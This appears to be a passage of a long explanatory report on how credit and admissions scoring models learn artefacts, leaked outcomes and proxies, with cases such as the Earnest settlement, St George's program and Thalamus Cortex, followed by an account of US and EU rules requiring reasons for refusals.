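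Checking columns one at a time can miss leakage. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets and checked them for leakage. The researchers work for a vendor, zypl.ai, and have an interest in the benchmark's success, but they publish the code for their checks. In the loan records of Bondora, which arranges loans in Estonia, Finland and Spain, they found 31 columns with information from after the lending decision. An earlier version of their procedure, which removed any column that predicted default with an AUC above 0.95 by itself, would have removed only one of the 31. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, while the 46 legitimate columns reached an AUC of 0.768.

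A dataset of loans to small American businesses lists each loan's term in months, which a lender would normally know from the start. Of the loans whose term was a multiple of 12, 3.6% had defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest. Loans that ran their full course kept a term in whole years, such as 60 or 84 months. The other terms apparently belong to loans that ended early, so the recorded term indicates whether a loan defaulted.

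Such faults have affected published comparisons of models. Liashkov and colleagues excluded HMEQ, a well-known dataset of home equity loans, because a rule had generated its default labels. BeyondArena, a general benchmark, dropped HMEQ in September 2026 after its curators found that near-duplicate records, number formats and missing entries alone could separate defaulters from other borrowers with an AUC of 0.953. A large comparison of credit models published earlier in 2026 had included HMEQ.

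Researchers differ on whether a model should use the lender's own assessments of risk. The 2018 LendingClub study treats the company's risk grades and interest rates as leaks. Liashkov and colleagues keep Bondora's estimates of default risk, because they existed when the lender made its decision. Such estimates don't reveal the outcome as a collection fee does, but a model that relies on them partly copies the judgement of the system it may be meant to replace, and will go wrong if that system changes.

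These examples come from public research files. They show that leakage is easy to miss, but not how often it gets into the models lenders use, which may have been checked more carefully.

### Loans from an unusual period

Payment relief during the COVID-19 pandemic changed the meaning of a clean credit record. In 2020, US law required lenders that agreed to postpone payments to keep reporting accounts as current if they were current before the postponement. A borrower could lose her job, stop paying with the lender's agreement and show no missed payments. A model trained on such records could wrongly rate people in badly affected jobs as safe borrowers because the relief had prevented or delayed their defaults.

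Researchers often leave out unusual years. *The Challenger* (2025), a study of when lenders should switch models, excludes LendingClub's loans from 2012 and 2013, when default rates were unusually low, and from 2018–2020, when applications fell sharply and default rates were unstable. Excluding these years makes the experiment cleaner, but lenders still have to make decisions in unusual years.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well on the 2016 loans as on the 2013 loans. The AUC of the boosted trees, for example, was 0.652 in 2013 and 0.659 in 2016. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities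 were now wrong by an average of seven to eight percentage points.

Adding one constant to every score, on the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses, removed 64–93% of this error. A uniform shift can still affect many decisions. If everyone's odds of default rose in proportion to the overall rate, an applicant whom the 2013 model placed at 3% would have a true risk of nearly 5%, and a lender with a 3% threshold would approve people it meant to refuse. The lender could not have made the correction in advance, because the constant was calculated from the 2016 outcomes.

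*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the AUC of its XGBoost models stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years, while the best cut-off for approving loans changed from year to year.

Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine why the default rate rose. The economy or the mix of borrowers may have changed. The data include only loans that had already ended, so early defaults may be overrepresented among recent loans. Using 2013 as the training year may also have widened the gap, since *The Challenger* excludes that year, among others, for its low default rate.

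Stable ranking does not prove that the relationship between the files and default stayed the same. When Shoeibi and colleagues planted artificial changes in the data, their checks responded clearly only to the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, and only for one type of model. They also had outcomes only for people who received loans, so their test could not have exposed a fault like the one at the invented branch.

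### Proxies and the Earnest settlement

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of 1.35 million loans, includes state and zip code among ten inputs it calls standard in credit scoring. A zip code can reflect the local job market, and it can also reflect race because many American neighbourhoods are segregated. It could even reflect the effect of the invented loan officer, if most of her customers lived near the branch.

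A proxy need not be an artefact in the strict sense. It may predict default as well in new data as in old, and the objection may be that lenders who use it judge people by what others like them have done. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a case that raised this issue, involving Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit any of them in the settlement, which was announced on 10 July 2025.

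The central allegation concerned the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, states that Earnest used this rate in its scorecard for refinancing loans until September 2017. The office alleged that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. People had chosen the scorecard's inputs and weights, so this was not a case of a deep network learning a proxy by itself.

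Another allegation is closer to artefact learning. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the scorecard, and Earnest had no policy on how they should record their reasons. The office alleged that Earnest later designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the decisions made on refinancing loans. If so, the model could have copied the underwriters' habits, and doing so would have improved its score on a held-out test against their decisions.

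The office also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices gave reasons that were wrong or too vague. Staff who refused an applicant picked reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu omitted some of the educational factors the models used, such as the cohort default rate and the school's rank. When the real reason was missing, staff allegedly chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its result.

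Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using the cohort default rate and school rank, and to end any remaining use of a rule that automatically refused non-citizens without a green card. It must test its underwriting models for discrimination every year, keep records of their data and settings, and send the office regular reports. It must also have methods for checking that every reason in a refusal notice is accurate. The settlement also calls for methods "to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting".

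### Why public cases are rare

There is very little public evidence of a deployed deep credit model failing because of an artefact. The Earnest scorecard was built by hand, the leakage examples come from research files, and the drift studies tested models that the researchers had trained.

The nearest recent case is that of Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for lenders. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Upstart (2025) said its models had responded to economic signals by reducing approvals and raising interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Pape, in *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*, reports that the chief executive, Dave Girouard, admitted the model was "overreacting". But Upstart's press release about the same results quoted him as saying the platform was "performing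 exactly as designed". The model may have been too cautious, but nobody has shown that it relied on an artefact.

Lenders have several reasons not to find or publish such failures. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that a proper test is very costly because it requires lending to a random sample of applicants, including high-risk people the lender would normally refuse. Unexpected defaults among approved applicants can also look like the result of a weaker economy, and Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate the possible causes even with hundreds of thousands of outcomes.

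A lender that finds an artefact has little to gain from announcing it. Publication could help competitors, reveal how to game the model and give refused applicants grounds to sue. US bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, and the Massachusetts office agreed to protect the confidential information that Earnest disclosed. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

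## Admissions systems that erred or could not account for their scores

More cases of faulty scoring have become public in admissions than in lending, mainly because staff, applicants and journalists looked for them. The systems use very different technology. One was a points program from the 1980s, another was a published formula, and the newest use language models to read essays and transcripts.

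### A program that matched its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected roughly three-quarters of them after reading only the application form. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a senior member of staff who helped read the forms, began writing a program to take over this first sift. He studied how the selectors marked the forms and adjusted the program until its gradings agreed with theirs 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the first sift.

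The form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It could deduct 15 points from an applicant it classed as non-Caucasian, and it deducted about three on average from women. Two doctors who taught at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality at the end of 1986. In 1988 the Commission found that the school had discriminated unlawfully, and that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The applicants had not known about the deductions. The school later contacted some of them and offered places to a few.

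The program had copied the selectors' existing bias, and without the deductions it would have agreed with them less often. St George's admitted a larger share of ethnic-minority students than most London medical schools, so selectors elsewhere may have been harsher on these applicants without leaving a record. Investigators could read the deduction at St George's because it was a number in a program.

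### GRADE and its successors

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin sorted applications for its PhD programme with a system called GRADE, which its builders, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, described in 2013. GRADE was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a credit scorecard, trained on the committee's past decisions. Its inputs included grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and the wording of recommendation letters. Reviewers saw a score on their own scale and the features that had influenced it most, so they could deal quickly with the highest- and lowest-scoring applicants and spend their time on those near the borderline. Waters and Miikkulainen reported that this reduced the number of full reviews by 71% and total reviewing time by at least 74%.

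Some of the weights were on single words in the letters. "Best", "award" and "research" raised the predicted chance of admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" lowered it. A referee who writes "good in class" may well be describing a weaker researcher, but may also come from a country where people praise sparingly, in which case the wording reflects the referee's habits more than the applicant's ability.

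The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, saying it had become too hard to maintain. Critics had objected that the system would preserve the biases of earlier committees. Neither the department's reason for stopping nor GRADE's accuracy figures, which measured agreement with those same committees, show whether the critics were right. Only reviewers saw GRADE's explanations of its scores, so refused applicants were not told if the word "good" had counted against them.

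Medical schools still build models to this standard. GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a list by a company that sells essay feedback to applicants, summarises two published examples. New York University's medical school trained a model on 14,555 applications and the decisions of 99 faculty screeners. Its AUC was about 0.83 for clear invitations and rejections but only 0.62–0.64 for applicants whom screeners had put on hold. The project's leader, Marc Triola, acknowledged that the model contains the "collective biases, flaws, strengths, and performance" of the faculty. The Zucker School of Medicine on Long Island removes each applicant's name, birthplace and photograph before its model reads the file. This blocks the route the St George's program used, although other fields can still carry the same information.

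### A published formula that people rejected

In 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel school exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, replaced them with grades from a formula. Teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual then ignored the estimates and used only the ranking. The share of a school's pupils who would receive a given grade was, in simplified form,

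P = C + r(q − p)

where C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade in the subject, q is the share that this year's pupils would be expected to get on the basis of their earlier exams, p is the same expectation for the recent pupils, and r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

Suppose 8% of a school's recent pupils got the top grade in chemistry, so C = 8%, and that q = 14%, p = 9% and r = 0.8. The result is 8 + 0.8 × (14 − 9) = 12%, or three pupils in a class of 25. The pupil the teachers ranked fourth cannot get the top grade, however good her work was. At a school where nobody had recently got the top grade and the new class looked much like the old ones, even the best pupil would not get it.

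Pupils in very small classes received their teachers' estimated grades, which were generous on average, and such classes were more common in fee-paying schools. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula and gave pupils their teachers' estimate wherever it was higher.

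Ofqual's formula involved no learned model, and anyone with the inputs could do the arithmetic. Ofqual published the details in a report of more than 300 pages on the day of the results. A pupil could get a true explanation of her grade, but the grade depended largely on earlier pupils' results at her school, which was what people found unfair. Publishing the details made this objection easier to state, but it came too late for outsiders to improve the formula. The Royal Statistical Society had offered the help of two experts in the spring, but declined the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign.

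Ofqual had tested the formula on the 2019 results. Teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so the test ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which made the formula look more accurate than it could be with teachers' rankings.

### Misread grades in Thalamus Cortex

American medical graduates train as specialists in hospital posts called residencies. They apply through a central service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). In 2025 the AAMC announced that every training programme on the service could use Cortex for free from July. Cortex is software for reviewing applications, made by the company Thalamus.

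Medical school grades are hard to compare. Schools use more than 40 grading scales, and the share of students who receive "honors" in a required hospital placement ranges from 5% at the strictest schools that award it to 99.9% at the most generous. Cortex addresses this by reading the grades from each transcript with text-recognition software, converting them to a standard form and showing the applicant's percentile. Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2024) describes the approach, which uses a language model to make the schools' records comparable.

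In the autumn of 2025, application reviewers noticed that some displayed grades were wrong. Thalamus responded on 6 October in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) and gave a fuller account ten days later in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025). Thalamus attributed the errors to the software misreading poor-quality or misaligned documents, and denied that an AI model had made up grades. It said that the original transcripts were always available and correct, that reviewers could not filter or sort applicants by the extracted grades, and that only about 10% of programmes had so far used Cortex to select applicants. After re-reading the affected documents with three OpenAI models and comparing the results with about 20,000 checked grades, it put accuracy at more than 99.3%.

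That figure is for single grades. If an applicant had seven placement grades, each with an independent 0.7% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong grade would be 1 − 0.993⁷ = 4.8%, or about one in 21. Errors caused by bad documents probably cluster, so fewer applicants would be affected, with more errors each, and an applicant's risk would depend partly on how her school laid out and scanned its transcripts. The figure also describes Cortex after the repairs. For the period before them, the company said only that accuracy was consistent with earlier years.

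Thalamus also said that only ten of more than 4,000 customer inquiries reported inaccurate grades, and that in every case the reviewer had found the correct grade in the original documents. This is limited reassurance, because a reviewer who never compared the displayed grade with the transcript would not have noticed an error to report. The ten cases are therefore very unlikely to include a reviewer who was misled. The company's defence also assumed that reviewers open the original documents, although Thalamus had earlier listed "Analysis of grades without manual review" as a key feature.

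A more critical article in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* described "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes, according to Futurism. Futurism calls the article an editorial, while GradPilot calls it a peer-reviewed audit. Neither Futurism nor GradPilot gives an error rate to compare with the company's 99.3%. An employment lawyer writes on Mondaq that doctors at a national meeting saw grades change on the screen, and that the company's chief executive told the magazine *WIRED* that the display had failed to keep up with fast clicking. This would be a different fault from misreading a scanned page.

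Thalamus said it did not email applicants because it did not want to create "unnecessary panic". It held a webinar for medical schools, planned another for applicants, and apologised to those who would have liked wider notice. It also promised that, from the following season, applicants could check their extracted grades in a portal. Until then, applicants, who were the people most likely to spot a mistake, could not see the grades that programmes saw.

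### Chad Markey's reconstruction

Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school, suspected that Cortex had done more than misread grades. He had good marks, strong letters and at least ten published papers, but he received a series of rejections after applying to 82 residency programmes in the 2025–26 season. His record showed three leaves of absence he had taken because of a severe autoimmune disease. Futurism reports that the leaves were officially "voluntary", and Mondaq reports that his application attributed them to "personal reasons".

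Markey requested his data under a state privacy law and also tried to rebuild the system. He used AI coding tools to write a program based on the company's patents, then ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. Applicants whose leave had an accurate medical description scored much higher than those whose leave was described as being for "personal reasons". Mondaq attributes the gap to sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is.

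A reconstruction like this cannot prove what the live product did. A patent describes an invention that a company may never build or may build differently. Markey also had to fill in details that the patents left out, such as the exact sentiment model and the weight on its output, and the size of the gap depends on those choices. Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked any applicants in that season. Five of the 82 programmes told *WIRED* that they had not used Cortex, and some of the other 77 may not have used it either.

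A simpler explanation is that selectors could have held Markey's leave of absence against him without any help from software. Locklear (2024) reports on a Yale study which found that medical students who take a leave of absence are less likely to obtain a residency or fellowship, and that this disproportionately affects Black students. The study came out more than a year before the AAMC made Cortex free to every programme. Mondaq's claim that a person "would not have done that" is hard to reconcile with the study's finding.

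After Markey began emailing programmes directly, he received ten offers, presumably of interviews, since a central matching system allocates the posts. He later secured a psychiatry residency at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. A personal email draws attention to an application whether software or a tired reader had passed over it, so the ten offers are not the conclusive evidence against the software that Futurism takes them to be.

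Markey's experiment shows that a scorer like the one he built can penalise applicants for a vague phrase. To check the live product for this fault directly, someone could submit the same application twice, changing only the description of the leave, and compare everything the reviewer sees. Markey could not run this test, but Thalamus or one of its customers could do so in an afternoon.

The company's own pages also leave applicants with questions. Thalamus promises "No automatic filtering, selection or rejection" and no "black box" scoring. But according to its *Methodology for the Academic Career Interest Badge in Cortex* (2025), Cortex also attaches a badge to applicants whose personal statements suggest an interest in an academic career. The badge does not rank applicants, but it shows selectors the software's interpretation of an essay. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and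 colleagues, 2026) adds that programmes build their own scorecards in Cortex. Two hospitals using the same software may therefore weigh the same file differently, and an applicant would need to ask each of them.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech, a public university, received 57,622 first-year applications for 2025. Each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. In the application cycle that opened in August 2025, the university replaced one of the two readers with a language model. A second person now reads the essay if the human and model scores differ by more than two points. The university says that the model only confirms the human score and that admissions staff make every final decision.

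The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* reports that Virginia Tech trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. The university's *FAQs* name the psychologist Louis Hickman as leader of the research team and describe the model as "rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness", but give no figures. Virginia Tech discloses more than most universities by telling applicants that the model exists and when its score brings in another reader, but applicants cannot find out how often the model agrees with people or whether it does so equally well for different groups.

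Whether the lower threshold is stricter than the old one depends on how the model's scores are spread. A model that gave every essay 8 points without reading it would be within two points of any human score from 6 to 10. If three-quarters of human scores fell in that range, the model would confirm all of those. Models trained to minimise error tend to give scores closer to the average than individual readers do. The rate of agreement therefore means little unless the university also reports how well the model picks out the best and worst essays.

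The rule also misses any mistake that the model and the reader share. Two human readers may have different habits, and if their scores differ widely, a third reader steps in. But a model trained on past scores has learned the habits that many readers had in common. If the model and today's reader both overrate long essays, their scores will agree and nobody will check them.

The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours. At two minutes per essay, reading all of the roughly 230,000 essays once would take about 7,700 hours, so the estimate apparently does not subtract the time for extra readings after a disagreement.

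Other universities have been less open. Applicants to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill learned from the student newspaper that the university was using AI to assess the grammar and style of their essays, and the university updated its website after criticism. In November 2026 Syracuse University announced that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts, according to Higher Ed Dive. The system will convert grades to a uniform scale and write a short summary of each application, and staff will be able to ask it questions about the file, but people will make every decision. Syracuse tested the system on past applications without personal details, but did not immediately answer questions about which software it would use. Converting grades is the task that went wrong in Cortex, and a summary can also mislead by leaving something out.

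### What a reader of essays or transcripts could learn

Length is the best-known candidate for an artefact in essay scoring. In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that he could predict most of the scores on sample essays released by the makers of the SAT admissions test from length alone. People had given those scores, so a model trained on them would learn to reward length too. Length can be relevant, since a longer essay can develop an argument further, but words that add nothing should not earn credit.

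Vocabulary can mislead in a similar way. Perelman and a group of students later wrote a program that produced grammatical nonsense full of rare words, and commercial essay-scoring software gave it high marks. That software was much simpler than a modern language model, which would probably recognise the nonsense. Fluent, conventional prose may be a greater problem for the newer models. In *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Aid in Surgery Resident Selection* (Turner, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), residency applications created by generative AI received a median global score of 27.51, compared with 24.46 for real ones. The CVs scored about the same, and the difference came from the other parts of the application. The invented applicants may have had better credentials on paper, so the result does not isolate the effect of writing style. Turner and colleagues conclude that generative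 AI cannot yet reliably replicate human review of applications.

Essay style also carries information about an applicant's background. In 2021, AJ Alvero and colleagues examined 240,000 essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. The content and style of the essays correlated more strongly with household income than SAT scores did. Any model that processes whole essays therefore has access to a proxy for income, even if income is not an input. Whether it uses the proxy depends on the scores it was trained to match. In *Large Language Models in Otolaryngology Residency Admissions*, Halagur, Balakrishnan and Ayoub (2024) asked OpenAI models that had not been trained for admissions to act as members of a selection committee and choose among candidates of different races, genders and sexual orientations. The models' choices showed demographic bias.

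A transcript's layout can affect how software processes it. In the simplest case, software misreads an awkward page, as in the Cortex errors. A model trained on scanned transcripts and past decisions could also recognise an applicant's school from the fonts and columns, much as Zech and colleagues' network recognised a hospital from its X-rays. It could then rate her by how selectors had treated earlier applicants from that school, even if the school's name were removed from the page. No study cited here shows a deployed admissions model doing this.

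A university could test for several of these faults on its own files by padding an essay with empty sentences, replacing plain words with rare ones, or putting the same transcript in another school's format, then checking whether the score changes. It could also check whether the gap between the model's score and the human score grows with essay length. Prompting a language model to justify its score is easier, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it.

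### Whether a human final decision removes the problem

Virginia Tech, Syracuse and Thalamus all answer criticism by pointing out that people make the decisions. How much this protects applicants depends on which files those people read and what they see first.

At St George's, people interviewed and chose among the applicants who passed the program's first sift, so they could correct its mistakes only in that group. Zucker's model works at the same stage, and according to GradPilot it reduces about 5,000 applications a year to between 1,500 and 2,000 for the committee to review. About 37% of the applicants it recommends for interview are false positives, which the committee can catch. The committee is much less likely to discover a strong applicant among the more than 3,000 it does not review, although the model passes cases to people when its confidence is low.

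Virginia Tech's arrangement is stronger because a person reads every essay, but that reader no longer has a human partner whose mistakes were at least partly different. With Cortex, reviewers can open the whole file but do not have to. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* cites an analysis of more than 6,400 residency applications, nearly half of which did not receive a full review, possibly in part because of the workload. Reviewers under that pressure have good reason to trust a percentile on a dashboard.

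These systems save time because people read less, or less carefully, than before. Describing them as under human control doesn't remove the trade-off between saving time and catching mistakes. GRADE saved 74% of reviewing time by directing reviewers' attention away from applicants with very high and very low scores, for whom the model's mistakes were least likely to be noticed.

Reviewers also see one file at a time, and many of these faults show up only across many files. A reviewer at St George's who looked at a single low score would have had no reason to connect it with the applicant's surname. The selectors would not have been a reliable safeguard anyway, because the program had learned its deductions from them.

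Software can also be used to correct human reviewers' mistakes. Another team at New York University built a model to screen residency applicants and looked at cases where it disagreed with the reviewers. HealthExec reports that, in most of the near-misses, the heads of the programme felt that the reviewer had overlooked the applicant or given too much weight to one factor, such as a low exam score. Here the model's rating prompts a second look at people who would otherwise be refused, so a mistaken rating wastes some reading time but doesn't deprive anyone of a place.

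Universities could measure how much a rating influences their staff by hiding it from a random share of them and comparing the decisions. New York University's medical school ran a related trial in 2019 with about 3,700 applications, and found no significant difference between the overall rates at which its model and its faculty recommended interviews. However, the model and the faculty could recommend the same share of applicants and still choose different people.

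## The view that every refused applicant is owed a reason

The applicants St George's marked down for their surnames could not object, because the school never told them why it had rejected them. Some respond to such cases by calling for a reason to be given for every refusal, however accurate the model behind it. US law has required a version of this from lenders since the 1970s. More recent laws in the European Union and Colorado also cover universities, but refused students can still demand much less than refused borrowers.

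### Why accuracy is not enough

A reason would help the woman whose bank refused her a car loan over two missed payments and heavy card use. If she learns that both facts counted against her, instead of having to guess, she can check them. The missed payments might belong to someone with a similar name, and without them the bank would have approved her. If the records are correct, she can plan, since paying her cards down from 90% of the limit to 12% would bring her just under the bank's risk threshold. She may also accept the facts but dispute what they mean, for example because she was in hospital when she missed the payments.

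A more accurate model would not change this. Even if the bank's probabilities are exactly right, about 94 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay, and the bank refuses them all because the other six would cost it too much. The bank has judged her as one of a group, and she knows things about herself that it does not. Greater accuracy helps applicants as a whole, but no applicant can learn from it whether the bank had the right facts about her.

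In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh based a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. On her account, an institution that hides its reasons wrongs even the people it judges correctly, because they have to live under rules they cannot navigate.

The duty also changes how institutions behave. When Congress added it to US lending law in 1976, a Senate report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their refusals. It also said refused applicants would learn where their credit was weak. St George's could hardly have kept its deductions if it had needed to write "born abroad" in its rejection letters.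 But it could have written something vague instead, so the argument works only if somebody can check that the reasons are true.

Supporters differ over whether a reason is valuable in itself. Some think an institution owes a reason out of respect, even to an applicant who can do nothing with it. Others value reasons for their effects, and should accept anything that protects applicants better instead, such as an automatic second review. But these alternatives often depend on reasons too, because an applicant who does not know what counted against her cannot tell the second reviewer which facts to check again.

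The word "reason" is also ambiguous. It can mean the factor that lowered the score or a justification for counting that factor. A borrower who learns that the age of her car counted against her knows the factor but not the justification. Vredenburgh's argument seems to require both, since it is hard to dispute a rule without knowing its purpose, but the laws mostly require only the factor.

### What American lenders must disclose

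The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on those rules. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them.

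The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation's text, as BankersOnline reproduces it, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, although the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

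The duty does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but need not explain the connection.

The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that looks further into applicants who score between 600 and 700. A refusal there would usually depend on both the score and the review, so the notice must give reasons from both. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as one against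 lending to people who have declared bankruptcy, the lender must name the factor that triggered it.

When a lender uses a credit score in refusing an applicant, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and, usually, up to four factors that lowered it. Those factors do not count as the lender's own reasons, because the lender may have refused the applicant over something the score left out. An applicant's rights under this law also depend on how the lender obtained its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example.

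A borrower can sue over a breach of the ECOA, and Congress extended the time limit for doing so from two years to five (Federal Register, 2011). The longer limit matters because one notice seldom looks wrong by itself, and an applicant may learn only years later that the stated reason was not the real one.

### Finding the principal reason

Even with a simple scorecard, a refusal does not always have one obvious principal reason. Suppose a lender awards points for card use, account age and recent enquiries (other lenders' checks on the applicant's record), and approves anyone with at least 90 points. An applicant gets 20, 20 and 10, for a total of 50. To find out which factor hurt her most, the lender has to compare her points for each one with a baseline.

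| | Card use | Account age | Recent enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant's points** | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| **Maximum** | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| **Shortfall from maximum** | **40** | 30 | 30 |
| **Average of applicants who just passed** | 35 | 45 | 12 |
| **Shortfall from that average** | 15 | **25** | 2 |

The applicant's main problem depends on the comparison: it is her card use relative to the maximum score, but the age of her accounts relative to people who just passed. Both calculations are correct and use the same score.

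Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The commentary does not mention comparison with the maximum points, which gives a different main reason here, so a lender that relied on it would have trouble defending its notice.

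There is a good argument for comparing applicants with the average scores of people who narrowly passed, rather than with the maximum scores. Those people average 12 points out of 40 for recent enquiries, and hardly anyone comes near the maximum. Comparing this applicant with the maximums makes enquiries look as damaging as account age, although the applicant is close to average on enquiries and far below average on account age.

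But the two approved comparisons can also give different answers. If the averages for all applicants were 42, 38 and 20, her shortfalls would be 22, 18 and 10, and card use would again come first. The lender could then choose either answer. A notice listing both card use and account age would be accurate under both methods, which is a practical argument for giving more than one reason.

The comparison with maximums does have one advantage for this applicant, since it measures her room for improvement. Full points for card use would raise her score to exactly 90, enough for approval. Full points for account age would raise it only to 80, and she can only wait for her accounts to age. A comparison with people who passed shows her how she differs from them, but not what she should do next. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that participants in a 2020 CFPB event on improving the notices proposed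 adding steps that applicants could take to improve their chances.

Boosted trees and deep networks have no table of points, so the lender must first estimate how much each factor contributed to an applicant's score. It then faces the same choice of comparison.

### Complex models and two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars, which are public statements of how it reads the law. Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, said that the duty to give reasons applies to every credit decision, including those made by models the lender does not understand well enough to explain. A lender that cannot give specific reasons for a model's refusals therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse people.

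The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned the sample forms on which lenders tick standard reasons. If none of the printed reasons is the true one, the lender must write in the true reason and may not tick the closest match. According to the circular, if a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thought of profession as a guide to future income. Likewise, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

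The CFPB thought complex models made this precision more important. Borrowers expect a lender to look at their debts and payments, but are unlikely to guess that it looked at their shopping. The lender does not have to explain why a factor matters, so the factor's name may be the only clue the borrower gets.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The legal effect was small because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no duties of their own, and the statute, regulation and commentary remain in force. The 2023 circular quoted the rule against ticking the closest reason from an appendix to Regulation B. A revision in April 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, but National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*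 (2026) does not list the notice duty among the core changes.

The withdrawal still gives lenders more room to argue about how specific a reason must be, because the examples about professions and shopping appeared in the circular but not in the commentary. It may also have made federal enforcement less likely. But state officials can enforce the same law, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal. The office alleged that Earnest's staff picked another reason when the menu lacked the real one, which is almost exactly what the appendix forbids.

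### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it permits such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". A European applicant generally has to ask for this information about her own case, whereas an American lender must act without waiting for a complaint.

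Credit agencies seemed to fall into a gap between these rules. The lender made the decision without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency said that it had decided nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

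In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what an applicant can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency said it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her background. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

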